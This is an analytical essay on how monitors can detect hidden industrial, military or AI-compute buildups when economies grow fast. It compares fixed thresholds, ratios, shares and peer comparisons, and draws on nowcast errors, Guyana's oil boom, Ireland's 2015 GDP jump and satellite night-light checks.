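A fixed threshold requires no forecast or world total, and it catches a large site regardless of what the rest of the economy is doing. But ordinary sites grow past it, and how quickly they do so depends on how their sizes are distributed. Suppose sizes follow a power law, so that the number of sites larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^−α. If α is 1, half as many sites exceed 200 megawatts (MW) as exceed 100 MW. When every site grows by a factor *G*, all the sites that were above *T*/*G* are now above the limit *T*, which multiplies the number above the limit by *G*^α. With α still at 1, five years of 30% growth (a *G* of 3.7) raises that number from 50 to 186, while five years of 3% growth raises it from 50 to 58.

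The exponent for data centres may be somewhat smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Those ranges fit any exponent from about 0.4 to 1, which would multiply the number of flagged sites by 1.8 to 3.6 over the five years if existing sites get larger. If growth instead adds new sites with the same mix of sizes, the number above the limit rises 3.7-fold whatever the exponent.

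Raising the limit as the economy grows, from 100 MW to 371 MW over the five years, keeps the number of flagged sites roughly constant, but a hidden 150 MW site would fall below the limit after about a year and a half. The analyst could instead keep the limit at 100 MW and reduce the work each alarm creates, for example by requiring every site above the limit to register and inspecting only those with odd-looking registrations. Neither approach catches an actor who builds four 75 MW sites.

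### Limits on AI training

Rules on AI training show what happens to fixed thresholds in a field that is growing explosively. They usually measure *training compute*, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models itself, according to a Commission text published by PPC Land (2025). California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting rules on developers who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require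 approval and monitoring above 10²². Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, so there is no agreement on where danger begins.

The training compute of the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is about 300% growth a year, more than twice the fastest rate in Binder's table.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed limits and how many would exceed limits set relative to the largest training run so far. They projected the total compute used for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to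 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The table gives their median forecasts. The totals for the fixed limits are cumulative, but each count for the relative limit covers a single year. To make the two comparable, the third column gives the increase from each total to the next.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | New above 10²⁵ that year | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New within a factor of ten of the largest |
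|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 15 |

Under the fixed threshold, the EU's regulators would have more than twice as many new models to examine in 2028 as in 2025, whereas the number would stay about the same each year under the relative limit. The 90% range for the 2028 total is 103 to 306.

The last column stays steady largely because the method assumes that the distribution of sizes relative to the largest model hardly changes. There is some historical support for this assumption. Between 2020 and 2023, the yearly number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11, with no clear trend, while the total above 10²⁴ FLOP rose from 0 to 19. Every observed count for those four years also fell within the method's 90% range, but Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to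 the same period, which weakens this evidence. A somewhat better test is 2024, for which the method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI counted 24, though Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Its median for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database omits many smaller models, so both probably undercount models far below the largest.

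### What happened by 2026

The evidence so far fits the forecast for fixed limits, though nobody can check it closely. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports a 2024 pace of about two a month, which would have brought the total to 45 by the end of 2025, the same as Kumar and Manning's median. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU limit in the coming months, which is compatible with the 32 forecast for the year.

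Even a complete list of models would leave the count uncertain, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It lists another 22 models that are probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but could be above it. Regulators can demand figures from developers, but no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

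A relative limit also requires someone to know the size of the largest training run. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, the largest estimate is about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 3. But the list has no figures for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one of them used more, a limit tied to the largest known run would have been lower than intended.

One developer can also move a relative limit a long way. Before Grok 3, the largest released model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a limit at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 3 would have raised that limit ninefold. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only six, including Grok 3, would be above the new limit, and GPT-4 would be below it. A limit based on the tenth-largest model would be steadier, and Epoch AI already defines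 "frontier" models in its data as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other companies had put much of their computing power into experiments that made training more efficient. A developer could therefore build up a lot of computing power and produce a more capable model without an unusually large training run.

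### Pressure to lower the limit

Politicians have mostly argued about raising the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own firms. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

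Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower compute limits. Estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous system requires 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It would require only 10²² FLOP after about four years at the slowest rate, or after less than 14 months at the fastest. Developers could then train it without approval or monitoring unless the treaty's members lowered the limits for both banned and monitored training.

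To keep the number of models above the limit steady, a regulator would have to raise the limit about fourfold a year. To keep covering models with the same dangerous capability, the regulator would have to lower it at least threefold a year. After two years, the two limits would differ by a factor of at least 144. Raising the EU limit therefore makes sense if the aim is to cover the few most capable models, but not if the aim is to cover any model that could help someone build a weapon.

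Lowering the threshold brings many more sites into the search. Koopmanschap and Barten measure computing sites in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match a site's performance. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 MW, and one with 100 draws about 0.1 MW. By the counts they cite, lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 100 would multiply the number of data centres to check by between 8 and 90. The smaller sites would also be among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity. Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They would also restrict research on algorithms so that the limits would not have to keep falling.

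A rule on training compute alone may also be easy to evade, because developers can spread training over several smaller clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends requiring clusters to register if their speed or memory exceeds a limit. A monitor would then have a second fixed threshold to update as hardware improves.

### Ratios

A ratio detects an actor that diverts a larger share of its own resources to a buildup. If a country raises military production from 3% to 6% of its total output, the ratio doubles whether output is growing 3% or 30% a year, and the analyst needs no information about other countries. Errors that affect both military production and total output, such as a faulty price index, largely cancel, but independent errors of 2% in each produce an error of about 2.8% in the ratio.

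A buildup that keeps pace with the economy leaves the ratio unchanged. If a country's economy doubled every year and it always spent 3% of output on its military, its military budget would be 32 times as large after five years. China is a milder real example, since its military spending long remained a fairly steady share of a fast-growing GDP. An analyst can detect such a buildup by also tracking the numerator, in this case military spending itself, but this brings back the false alarms of a fixed threshold.

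New technology also changes what ratio is normal. OpenAI's computing centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while their computing power rose from about 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Computing power per gigawatt therefore rose by about 74% in two years. An analyst who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would expect about 980,000 H100-equivalents, and might conclude that OpenAI had more than 700,000 too many when it had only bought newer chips. If she used the same ratio to estimate an undeclared site's computing power from its electricity use, she would miss more than two-fifths of it.

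For the largest training runs the drift is faster. Epoch AI finds that their compute has grown about fourfold a year while their power draw has only doubled each year, because chips became more efficient, calculations less precise and training runs longer. A conversion from power to compute that isn't updated would therefore be wrong by a factor of about two after one year and eight after three.

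Comparing an actor's ratio with the typical ratio of similar actors in the same year removes drift that affects them all. If every large AI company gets 74% more computing from each gigawatt, none stands out. However, the first company to adopt a new technology looks abnormal until the others catch up, and the comparison misses a buildup that they all start together. If a country automates early and builds machinery and metals plants before its neighbours do, the comparison also cannot distinguish the peaceful industrial explosion that Binder describes from a military one.

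### Shares

A share catches an actor that outgrows everyone else, even if its internal ratios never change. Let *s* be its share, *a* its growth rate and *r* the growth rate of all the others together. The quantity *s*/(1 − *s*), which is the actor's size relative to the others, is multiplied by (1 + *a*)/(1 + *r*) each year. The time to grow from a share *s*₀ to a share *s*₁ is therefore

*t* = log[(*s*₁/(1 − *s*₁)) / (*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀))] / log[(1 + *a*)/(1 + *r*)]

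Suppose an actor starts with 0.5% of the world's computing power and grows 80% a year, and the analyst raises an alarm at 5%.

| Growth of everyone else | Time until the alarm | Actor's size at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.2 years | 12 times its first size |
| 30% a year | 7.2 years | 70 times its first size |

In the faster-growing world, the alarm comes three years later, and the actor is nearly six times larger by then. If the others also grew 80%, the alarm would never come. Lowering the limit from 5% to about 1.9% would bring the alarm back to 4.2 years, but more ordinary actors would then exceed it. The analyst could also raise an alarm when a share grows quickly, whatever its level. In the 30% world, this actor's share rises by nearly two-fifths in the first year. But small actors often grow that fast for innocent reasons, as Amaral and colleagues found for firms, so this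 rule would cause more false alarms.

Small differences in relative growth matter a great deal if they last. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of the AI Futures Project's plan, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the US and China started with equal economies and grew 150% and 100% a year, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years. The US would gain 25% on China each year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25), and its share of their combined output would rise from 50% to 56% after one year, 66% after three and 90% after ten. Neither country would have to change the share of its output spent on its military, so an indicator based on that share would stay flat. At growth rates of 3% and 2%, the faster-growing country would be only 10% ahead after ten years.

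Calculating shares requires a reliable total. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only about 16 million were operating, assuming chips take three months to install. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 8.5% of the first total and 10.6% of the second, so whether it exceeded a 10% limit would depend on how long other companies took to install their chips. However, an error in the total changes every share by the same proportion, so an analyst can still see which actor is gaining on the others. Hidden capacity is a bigger problem because it is missing from both the owner's figure and the total.

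### Is the danger relative or absolute?

Whether a limit should be fixed or rise with the world economy depends on what makes a buildup dangerous. For AI models, Kumar and Manning ask whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. For weapons and industry, the choice depends on whether defenders become safer as they grow.

If the danger is conquest, shares are the right indicator. Suppose a country hides arms factories that use 3 GW, and its neighbour's economy grows 30% a year. If the neighbour always spends the same share of its output on defence, its defence spending will be 3.7 times as large after five years. A hidden force that could once have won a war might now lose badly. The statistical power to detect the factories in national electricity figures would have fallen from 44% to 11%, as calculated earlier, but the neighbour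 would have less to fear from missing them. Growth could also pay for better inspectors, missile defences and vaccine factories. On this view, a fixed limit wastes inspectors' time on ever more sites that no longer matter.

Indicators that rise with the economy may not work if a small force can do unlimited harm. A plant that makes enough material for one nuclear bomb a year can still destroy the same city after the economy has quadrupled, and more people may live there. A large defence budget helps only if it buys something that stops the bomb. Otherwise, the danger remains the same while the chance of detecting the plant falls by three-quarters. An indicator that rises with the economy makes this worse because it is designed to allow larger buildups as the economy grows.

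Suppose the danger from a hidden force of size *X*, against defenders of size *D*, depends on *X*/*D*^θ. If θ is 1, doubling the defenders halves the danger, so the limit should rise as fast as they grow, while if θ is 0 it should stay fixed. With θ at one half, 3.7-fold growth would justify raising a limit of 100 MW to 193 MW. If site sizes follow a power law with exponent 1, the number of ordinary sites above the limit would also rise by a factor of 1.93. For tanks and ordinary factories, θ is probably close to 1. For nuclear bombs and engineered diseases it is closer to 0, at least until someone builds a defence that works.

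AI is harder to classify because a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more capable as algorithms improve. At the slowest rate of improvement cited in *The Closing Window*, the stock could do the work of 243 times as many chips after five years, if its owners developed or stole the new algorithms. The defenders' chips also benefit, and the defenders keep adding more, so the hidden project should still fall behind in relative terms.

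Under Plan A, a hidden AI project might remain dangerous even as its share of all chips shrank. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects the US and China to be able to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a military project using the other 1.5% would take more than ten years to achieve runaway improvement in AI and a decisive advantage. If the monitored stock doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same size, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.0015% in ten years. An indicator based on share would therefore be close to zero just as the project approached success. In the plan, both countries also pause for about a decade once their AI reaches the level of the most gifted humans. Their extra chips would therefore run more systems of about the same ability, which might or might not be able to contain a more intelligent rival.

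The absolute view seems safer for this case, because nobody has tested whether large numbers of weaker AI systems can defend against a stronger one. But if the limit stays fixed or falls while ordinary sites multiply, the analyst needs a better way to distinguish them from abnormal ones.

### Comparing similar sites

An analyst can compare each site or region with others of the same kind in the same year, which requires neither a growth forecast nor a world total. Suppose the analyst's forecast of general growth has a typical error of ten percentage points, and individual regions typically differ from the average by three points for ordinary reasons. One region grows ten points faster because of a hidden buildup. A test that compares this region's growth with the forecast has about a 25% chance of detecting the buildup at a 5% false alarm rate. Comparing it with the average growth of 36 similar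 regions instead raises the chance to about 95% at the same false alarm rate.

The result of a peer comparison depends on choosing suitable peers. An AI data centre, for example, should be compared with other AI data centres, not with the national grid. An actor can exploit this by presenting a weapons plant as an ordinary member of a fast-growing industry. The largest actors may have no real peers, and where one government directs every steelworks in a country, all of them could depart from normal together.

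Comparisons can also use features other than growth. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing that 43% of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A computing centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. If such centres always had towers, seeing one would multiply the odds that a small building is a computing centre by about 33, but the odds for a large building by only 2.3. General growth does not affect this comparison unless it changes what small buildings contain. If thousands of firms opened compact automated factories that also needed heavy cooling, the 3% would rise and a tower on a small building would be much weaker evidence of a computing centre.

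### Confining fast growth to monitored zones

Governments could also try to keep the baseline steady. Under Plan A, as described on Astral Codex Ten, the US, China and the other participants would allow AI-assisted growth only in special economic zones that they all monitored closely. The purpose is to prevent an arms race and the secret use of advanced technology for weapons, but the restriction would also keep everywhere else fairly predictable.

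In the earlier example, a country's electricity use grows from 100 GW to 371 GW in five years. If growth outside the zones is only 3% a year, the outside uses 116 GW and the zones use 255 GW. Inspectors can check equipment inside the zones directly, so the analyst has to search for hidden loads only in the 116 GW. With a 2% error, her chance of detecting a 3 GW load is 36%, compared with 11% if she had to search the whole country. The zones would also let other countries see that one country was growing faster, which would give them a chance to respond before it was nine times their size.

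The proposal would require governments to keep highly profitable technology out of most of their territory and to admit foreign inspectors wherever they used it. Arms agreements have often not lasted as long as this one would need to. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

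The analyst would also need to account carefully for what crosses the zones' boundary. People outside would want the zones' products, including robots and machine tools that could build more factories. As these spread, growth outside would speed up and the baseline would start to move again. Even the electricity entering the zones would be difficult to measure. A 1% error in that figure would be about 2.6 GW, almost as much as the load the analyst was looking for, and would reduce her chance of detecting that load from 36% to 22%.

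## What official statistics and nowcasts did in economies that grew or swung sharply

In the earlier example, an analyst would probably have noticed a new military sector if her forecasts of output were typically off by one percentage point, but not if they were off by ten. Three recent cases show roughly how large these errors get in practice. Guyana began producing oil at the end of 2019 and became the fastest-growing economy in the world. Ireland's GDP rose by a quarter in 2015 because companies moved assets there. The pandemic made US output collapse and rebound within months.

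Guyana, Ireland and the pandemic are imperfect stand-ins for sustained worldwide growth. Guyana has roughly a million people and buys its oil equipment abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Ireland's jump was an accounting event that involved little new production there, and the pandemic was a fall and a recovery. But in each case one can compare what statisticians and forecasters expected with what they later reported.

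### How a nowcast works

The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, and its third estimate two months after that. A *nowcast* is an estimate of present growth made from partial data before the official figures appear. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published one since 2016, with a two-year interruption. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe the current version. It uses 35 series, including payrolls, retail sales, housing starts, exports, prices and surveys of manufacturers. In simplified form, the model for each series is

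*yᵢₜ* = μᵢ + λᵢ*fₜ* + *eᵢₜ*

Here *yᵢₜ* is the change in series *i* in month *t*, and μᵢ is its average. The factor *fₜ* is the movement common to all the series, λᵢ is how strongly series *i* responds to it, and *eᵢₜ* is the part specific to that series. The full model has several factors, including one for surveys and one for the labour market, and adds a slowly changing trend to output growth.

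The series arrive on different dates. When each one comes out, the model calculates how far it differs from the value that earlier data implied, and the nowcast changes by that difference multiplied by a weight. If retail sales rose 0.1% when the model implied 0.5%, a weight of 0.3 would lower the nowcast by 0.12 percentage points. The bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that weak manufacturing surveys and trade figures lowered the actual nowcast by 0.6 percentage points in one week of July 2023.

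The method depends on stable relationships. The bank re-estimates the model every quarter, but each estimate uses a single μ and a single λ for each series over the whole period since 1985, so a given change in payrolls always goes with the same change in the common factor. If robots began to replace workers, payrolls could fall while output surged, and the lost jobs would lower the nowcast as they would in a recession until enough new data had accumulated to change λ. The trend can drift, but the model is fitted to the gradual drift seen since the 1980s.

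### The pandemic

The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021, a week after estimating growth at 3.8%. The bank blamed the pandemic and the resulting volatility in the data, according to a notice quoted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021). It relaunched the nowcast in September 2023 with a redesigned model.

Most of the changes deal with large surprises. The size of ordinary shocks can now vary over time, and the model can classify an extreme month as an outlier, with a shock two to five times the usual size. A factor active only from March to September 2020 accounts for movements peculiar to the pandemic. The bank also added the slowly changing trend, allowed each factor to affect the others in later months, and began using all the data since 1985 instead of only the latest 15 years. It now publishes probability ranges with each estimate.

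Almuzara and colleagues calculated what the new model would have shown each week since 2006, using only the data available at the time. The table gives the last nowcast before the first official estimate for some of the most turbulent quarters. All figures are annualised, so they show how much output would change over a year at that quarter's pace.

| Quarter | Final nowcast | First official estimate | Third official estimate |
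|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, fourth | −2.6% | −3.8% | −6.3% |
| 2009, third | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 2020, second | −36.4% | −32.9% | −31.4% |
| 2020, third | 24.9% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| 2021, fourth | 3.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2022, first | 4.1% | −1.4% | −1.6% |
| 2022, second | 1.9% | −0.9% | −0.6% |

From 2006 to 2019, the final nowcast had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official estimate, so it typically missed by about 1.1 points. From the end of 2020 to early 2023, a period that excludes the two quarters of 2020 with the largest swings, the mean squared error was 7.7, a typical miss of 2.8 points. Changes to the model, through re-estimating its parameters and reclassifying outliers, caused 19% of the nowcast's movement in 2021 and 2022, up from 6% in 2017 to 2019.

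These figures probably make the new model look better than it would have in real time, because its designers already knew about the pandemic. The special factor begins in March 2020 and ends that September, but nobody could have known the end date that spring. Even with this hindsight, the nowcast for the second quarter fell to −143% in early May, after payrolls dropped by 20 million, which is impossible because output cannot fall by more than 100%. The probability ranges were also much too narrow. By the end of the third quarter, the 68% range was 2.7 points wide, but the nowcast missed the first official estimate by 8.2 points, about six standard deviations.

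An analyst could use a nowcast as a baseline and look for growth that appears in official GDP but not in the 35 series. Suppose a sector worth 1% of GDP appears within a single quarter, adding about four points to annualised growth. If the nowcast's errors are normally distributed and the false alarm rate is 5%, she would have had a 97% chance of detecting the sector before the pandemic and a 42% chance afterwards. If the sector takes a year to appear, it adds about one point to annualised growth each quarter, and the chance of detecting it in any given quarter falls to 22% before the pandemic and 10% afterwards.

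An analyst would do better to watch the individual series. If construction spending rose while payrolls, retail sales and surveys stayed flat, the excess would appear in *eᵢₜ* for construction as soon as that month's figure came out. But after repeated large errors in one series, the redesigned model raises its volatility estimate for that series. This improves the GDP estimate, but a buildup would soon be treated as noise. An analyst who relied on the model would therefore have to treat a rise in one series' estimated volatility as a sign of a possible anomaly.

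### Guyana

Guyana's economy grew by 2.1% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018, before the country produced oil, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *Guyana* (2019). In October 2019 the IMF forecast growth of 86% for 2020, and in April 2020 it cut the forecast to 53%, according to Mining Weekly's *World economy may be crashing but Guyana still seen growing 53%* (2020). The IMF (2019) had already warned that its forecast for 2020 might be too high. Oil production was starting from zero, so a small change in output would greatly change the growth rate.

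Later forecasts of total growth were not much better. The table compares some of them with what followed.

| Year | IMF forecast of total growth | Total growth | Growth outside oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38.4%, made in October 2023 | 33.8% | 12.3% |
| 2025 | 10.3%, made in spring 2025 | over 19% | about 14% |
| 2026 | 16.2%, published by April 2026 | 33.3% in the first half | 10.1% in the first half |

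The IMF's 2023 forecast, reported in OilNOW's *Latest IMF report sees accelerated growth projections for Guyana* (2023), was nearly five percentage points too high with less than three months of the year left. The IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) gives the growth figures for 2023 and the forecast for 2025. Pravda.ru's *Guyana's real economy expands by 33.3 per cent* (2026) gives the outcome for 2025, citing an IMF statement of July 2026. The forecast for 2026 is from the IMF's country page. CBC Barbados' *Guyana registers strong economic growth in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports the government's own figures for that half-year. The government expects growth of only 20.8% for the full year, presumably because output in the second half of 2025 already included a new oil field.

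The forecast for 2025 was about nine points too low for the whole economy but only about one point too low outside oil, where the IMF had expected 12.9%. So the two error sizes in the earlier example, one point and ten, occurred in the same country in the same year. A single year proves little, but a longer forecast went wrong in the same way. In 2019 the IMF expected GDP to reach about $15 billion in 2024, with oil providing about 40% of it, according to Guyana Chronicle's *IMF projects 86 per cent growth in real GDP*. That implied a non-oil economy of about $9 billion. GDP was actually about $24.7 billion, with oil providing 65% of it, but non-oil GDP was $8.6 billion, close to the forecast. The match is probably partly luck, since statisticians were revising how they calculated Guyana's GDP at the time.

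The errors in total growth came largely from a few oil projects, each with its own production vessel. In 2025 the IMF expected oil output to rise by 9%. OilNOW's *Improvements in infrastructure, productivity pushing Guyana’s non-oil GDP* explains that the IMF expected the new Yellowtail field to open in the second half of the year but contribute little before 2026. But production passed 900,000 barrels a day by the end of 2025, about 35% more than a year earlier. An analyst following the vessels and their output could have corrected the forecast months before the national accounts showed the error.

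If the oil industry had been a secret buildup, trade figures would have revealed it before GDP did. For 2019, the year before large-scale production, the IMF forecast unremarkable growth of 4.4% but estimated that imports for the oil industry would raise the current-account deficit to 22.7% of GDP. Equipment for a large project usually arrives before the project produces anything, so import data would have revealed the buildup about a year early. Import data would not reveal a buildup in a country that made its own equipment, or in the world as a whole.

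Once the oil was flowing, a second buildup would have been hard to see in ratios to total GDP. Government capital spending rose from 12.0% of GDP in 2023 to 12.6% in 2024, which looks like ordinary variation. As a share of non-oil GDP, it rose from 27.7% to 36.0%. In money terms, it rose by about 53%, while non-oil GDP grew by 18%. Most of the money went into roads and other infrastructure, but a weapons programme of the same size would have changed both ratios in the same way.

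Even with oil excluded, however, growth remains above its old baseline, because oil revenue pays for much of the growth in other sectors. The non-oil economy grew by 13.1% in 2024, several times as fast as the whole economy grew in 2017 and 2018. That growth also depends heavily on construction, which grew by 24.7% in the first half of 2026, while services grew by 7.2% and manufacturing by 3%. An undeclared factory in Guyana would therefore be easier to detect from its machinery or workers than from the concrete used to build it.

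### Ireland

In March 2016, Ireland's statisticians estimated that GDP had grown by 7.8% in 2015. In July they revised this to 26.3% (eolas Magazine, 2016). In *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), the Central Statistics Office called the increase unprecedented among developed economies, but the office had followed the international rules. The government told the Irish parliament that companies had moved large balance sheets to Ireland, so more economic activity now counted as Irish (Oireachtas, 2016). The EU's statistical office checked and confirmed the result in August.

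Central Statistics Office figures show that other measures of the same economy moved quite differently. The figures are in current prices, so the GDP increase they show is larger than 26.3%.

| Measure | 2014 | 2015 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | €193.2 billion | €255.8 billion | 32% |
| Gross national income (GNI) | €164.5 billion | €203.9 billion | 24% |
| Net national income | €133.6 billion | €142.3 billion | 7% |

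GDP counts everything produced in a country. GNI leaves out income that belongs to foreigners, such as the profits a foreign parent company earns in Ireland, and adds income that residents earn abroad. Net national income is GNI minus depreciation, the yearly loss of value of buildings, machines, patents and other assets. Ireland's depreciation doubled in one year, from €30.9 billion to €61.6 billion. An economy's assets do not ordinarily wear out twice as fast as the year before, so this was a strong sign that existing assets had moved to Ireland.

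The *Economic Statistics Review (ESRG) Report Dec 2016* (2016), from an expert group chaired by the central bank's governor, proposed a modified measure, GNI*, which subtracts two items from GNI. The first is the retained profits of firms that have moved their headquarters to Ireland. Ordinary GNI includes these profits as Irish income until the firm pays them out, although RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, notes that they ultimately belong to foreign investors. The second is depreciation on foreign-owned assets such as patents and leased aircraft. When a foreign company moves a patent to Ireland, GNI already excludes the profit that flows to the parent. But the company deducts depreciation on the patent before calculating that profit, so GNI still includes the deducted amount as Irish income.

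GNI* is more useful than net national income because it removes only the distorting part of depreciation and keeps depreciation on ordinary Irish assets. But the first GNI* figures came out a year after the 26.3% announcement and still showed effects of the multinationals, according to Business Post's *CSO's bid to shake off 'Lepronomics'*. An analyst who waited for an official correction would have lacked a usable baseline for about eighteen months after the end of 2015.

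She could have made a rough one sooner. In July 2016 the government was already telling the Oireachtas to look at consumer spending, taxes and jobs instead. Personal consumption had risen by only 4.5% in 2015, according to Fora's *The second-best eurozone economy grew 5% in 2015*. Exports had risen by 34.4% and imports by 21.7%. Imports were therefore a poor guide in Ireland, though they would have given early warning in Guyana, unless the analyst could separate machines and materials from patents and services.

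If a real industrial buildup worth 3% of GDP, or about €6 billion, had begun in Ireland in 2015, it would have been less than a tenth of the increase in GDP but roughly two-thirds of the increase in net national income. Ireland's statisticians had an even better source, a unit that collects data directly from the largest multinationals and had identified the relocations. Analysts can use such company records to see which firm caused a jump, which no national total shows.

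The episode also changed ratios to GDP. Ireland's estimated debt-to-GDP ratio fell from 88% to 80%, almost entirely because GDP had grown. A government in Ireland's position could have spent 32% more on its military in 2015 without that spending rising as a share of GDP. During a surge in AI investment, companies might well move patents, software or computing assets between countries on a much larger scale, so an analyst should probably avoid using GDP as a denominator for small countries.

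### Lights and electricity as independent checks

The Irish figures followed the rules, but some governments report growth that did not happen. Satellite measurements of light at night are one way to check, because economic activity tends to produce light and a statistics office cannot easily alter the measurements. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, by Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, combines the two sources in a weighted average, with more weight on lights where the official data are worse. Their VoxEU article applies this method to countries with the poorest data, assuming that errors cause a quarter of the variation in official growth rates. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, official figures showed output shrinking by 2.6% a year, but the lights suggested growth of 2.4%.

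That five-point difference shows how far official growth can be from the truth, but it could result from bad data collection as much as from dishonesty. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, tries to separate the two by comparing 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using satellite images of lights at night, World Bank GDP figures and Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. He finds that the same growth in lights goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures.

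Martinez finds that neither level of development nor economic structure, such as having industries that produce less light per dollar, explains the gap. The gap is also larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, including in years of low growth and before elections, according to an earlier version of the paper. That version also finds the gap only in the parts of GDP that rely on government information. A difference in industry would not produce this pattern. The size of the exaggeration is less certain, since the earlier version estimated that autocracies multiply true growth by 1.15 to 1.3, while the later version estimates 1.35.

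If this exaggeration stayed proportional to growth, it would distort reported GDP far more in an explosive economy. Suppose two countries of equal size both grow 2% a year, but one reports 2.7%. After five years, the one that exaggerates will appear 3.5% larger than the other. If both grow 30% and one reports 40.5%, it will appear 47% larger, and its military spending will look much smaller relative to GDP than it is. However, Martinez's data come from economies growing at ordinary rates, and a government whose economy was already growing 30% a year might see less reason to exaggerate.

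Martinez's result is an average over many countries and years, so it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year. He also looks for too little light for the output reported, whereas a hidden industry would produce light without reported output. An analyst could reverse the test, but would need to know fairly precisely how much light to expect. More frequent and local data would help. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao) uses lights to estimate growth every quarter, and finds that richer and more densely populated regions had larger declines during the pandemic.

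Lights would have been of mixed use in Guyana and Ireland. Most of Guyana's new output comes from a few ships at sea, so its GDP could more than double while towns on land grew only moderately brighter. In Ireland, relocating a patent there could raise GDP without adding any light. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that detailed images could help where production happens in one country and the income appears in another's accounts. An analyst could therefore have used lights to see that most of Ireland's jump was not physical and avoid a false alarm.

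Rapid changes in industry weaken the night-light check. Martinez's estimates rely on the relationship between light and output before 2014, when few factories ran without people. A windowless data centre or an automated factory working in the dark adds much output but little light, so the check could miss both honestly reported growth and a hidden buildup. Gas flares cause the opposite error, since they are very bright but add little to output.

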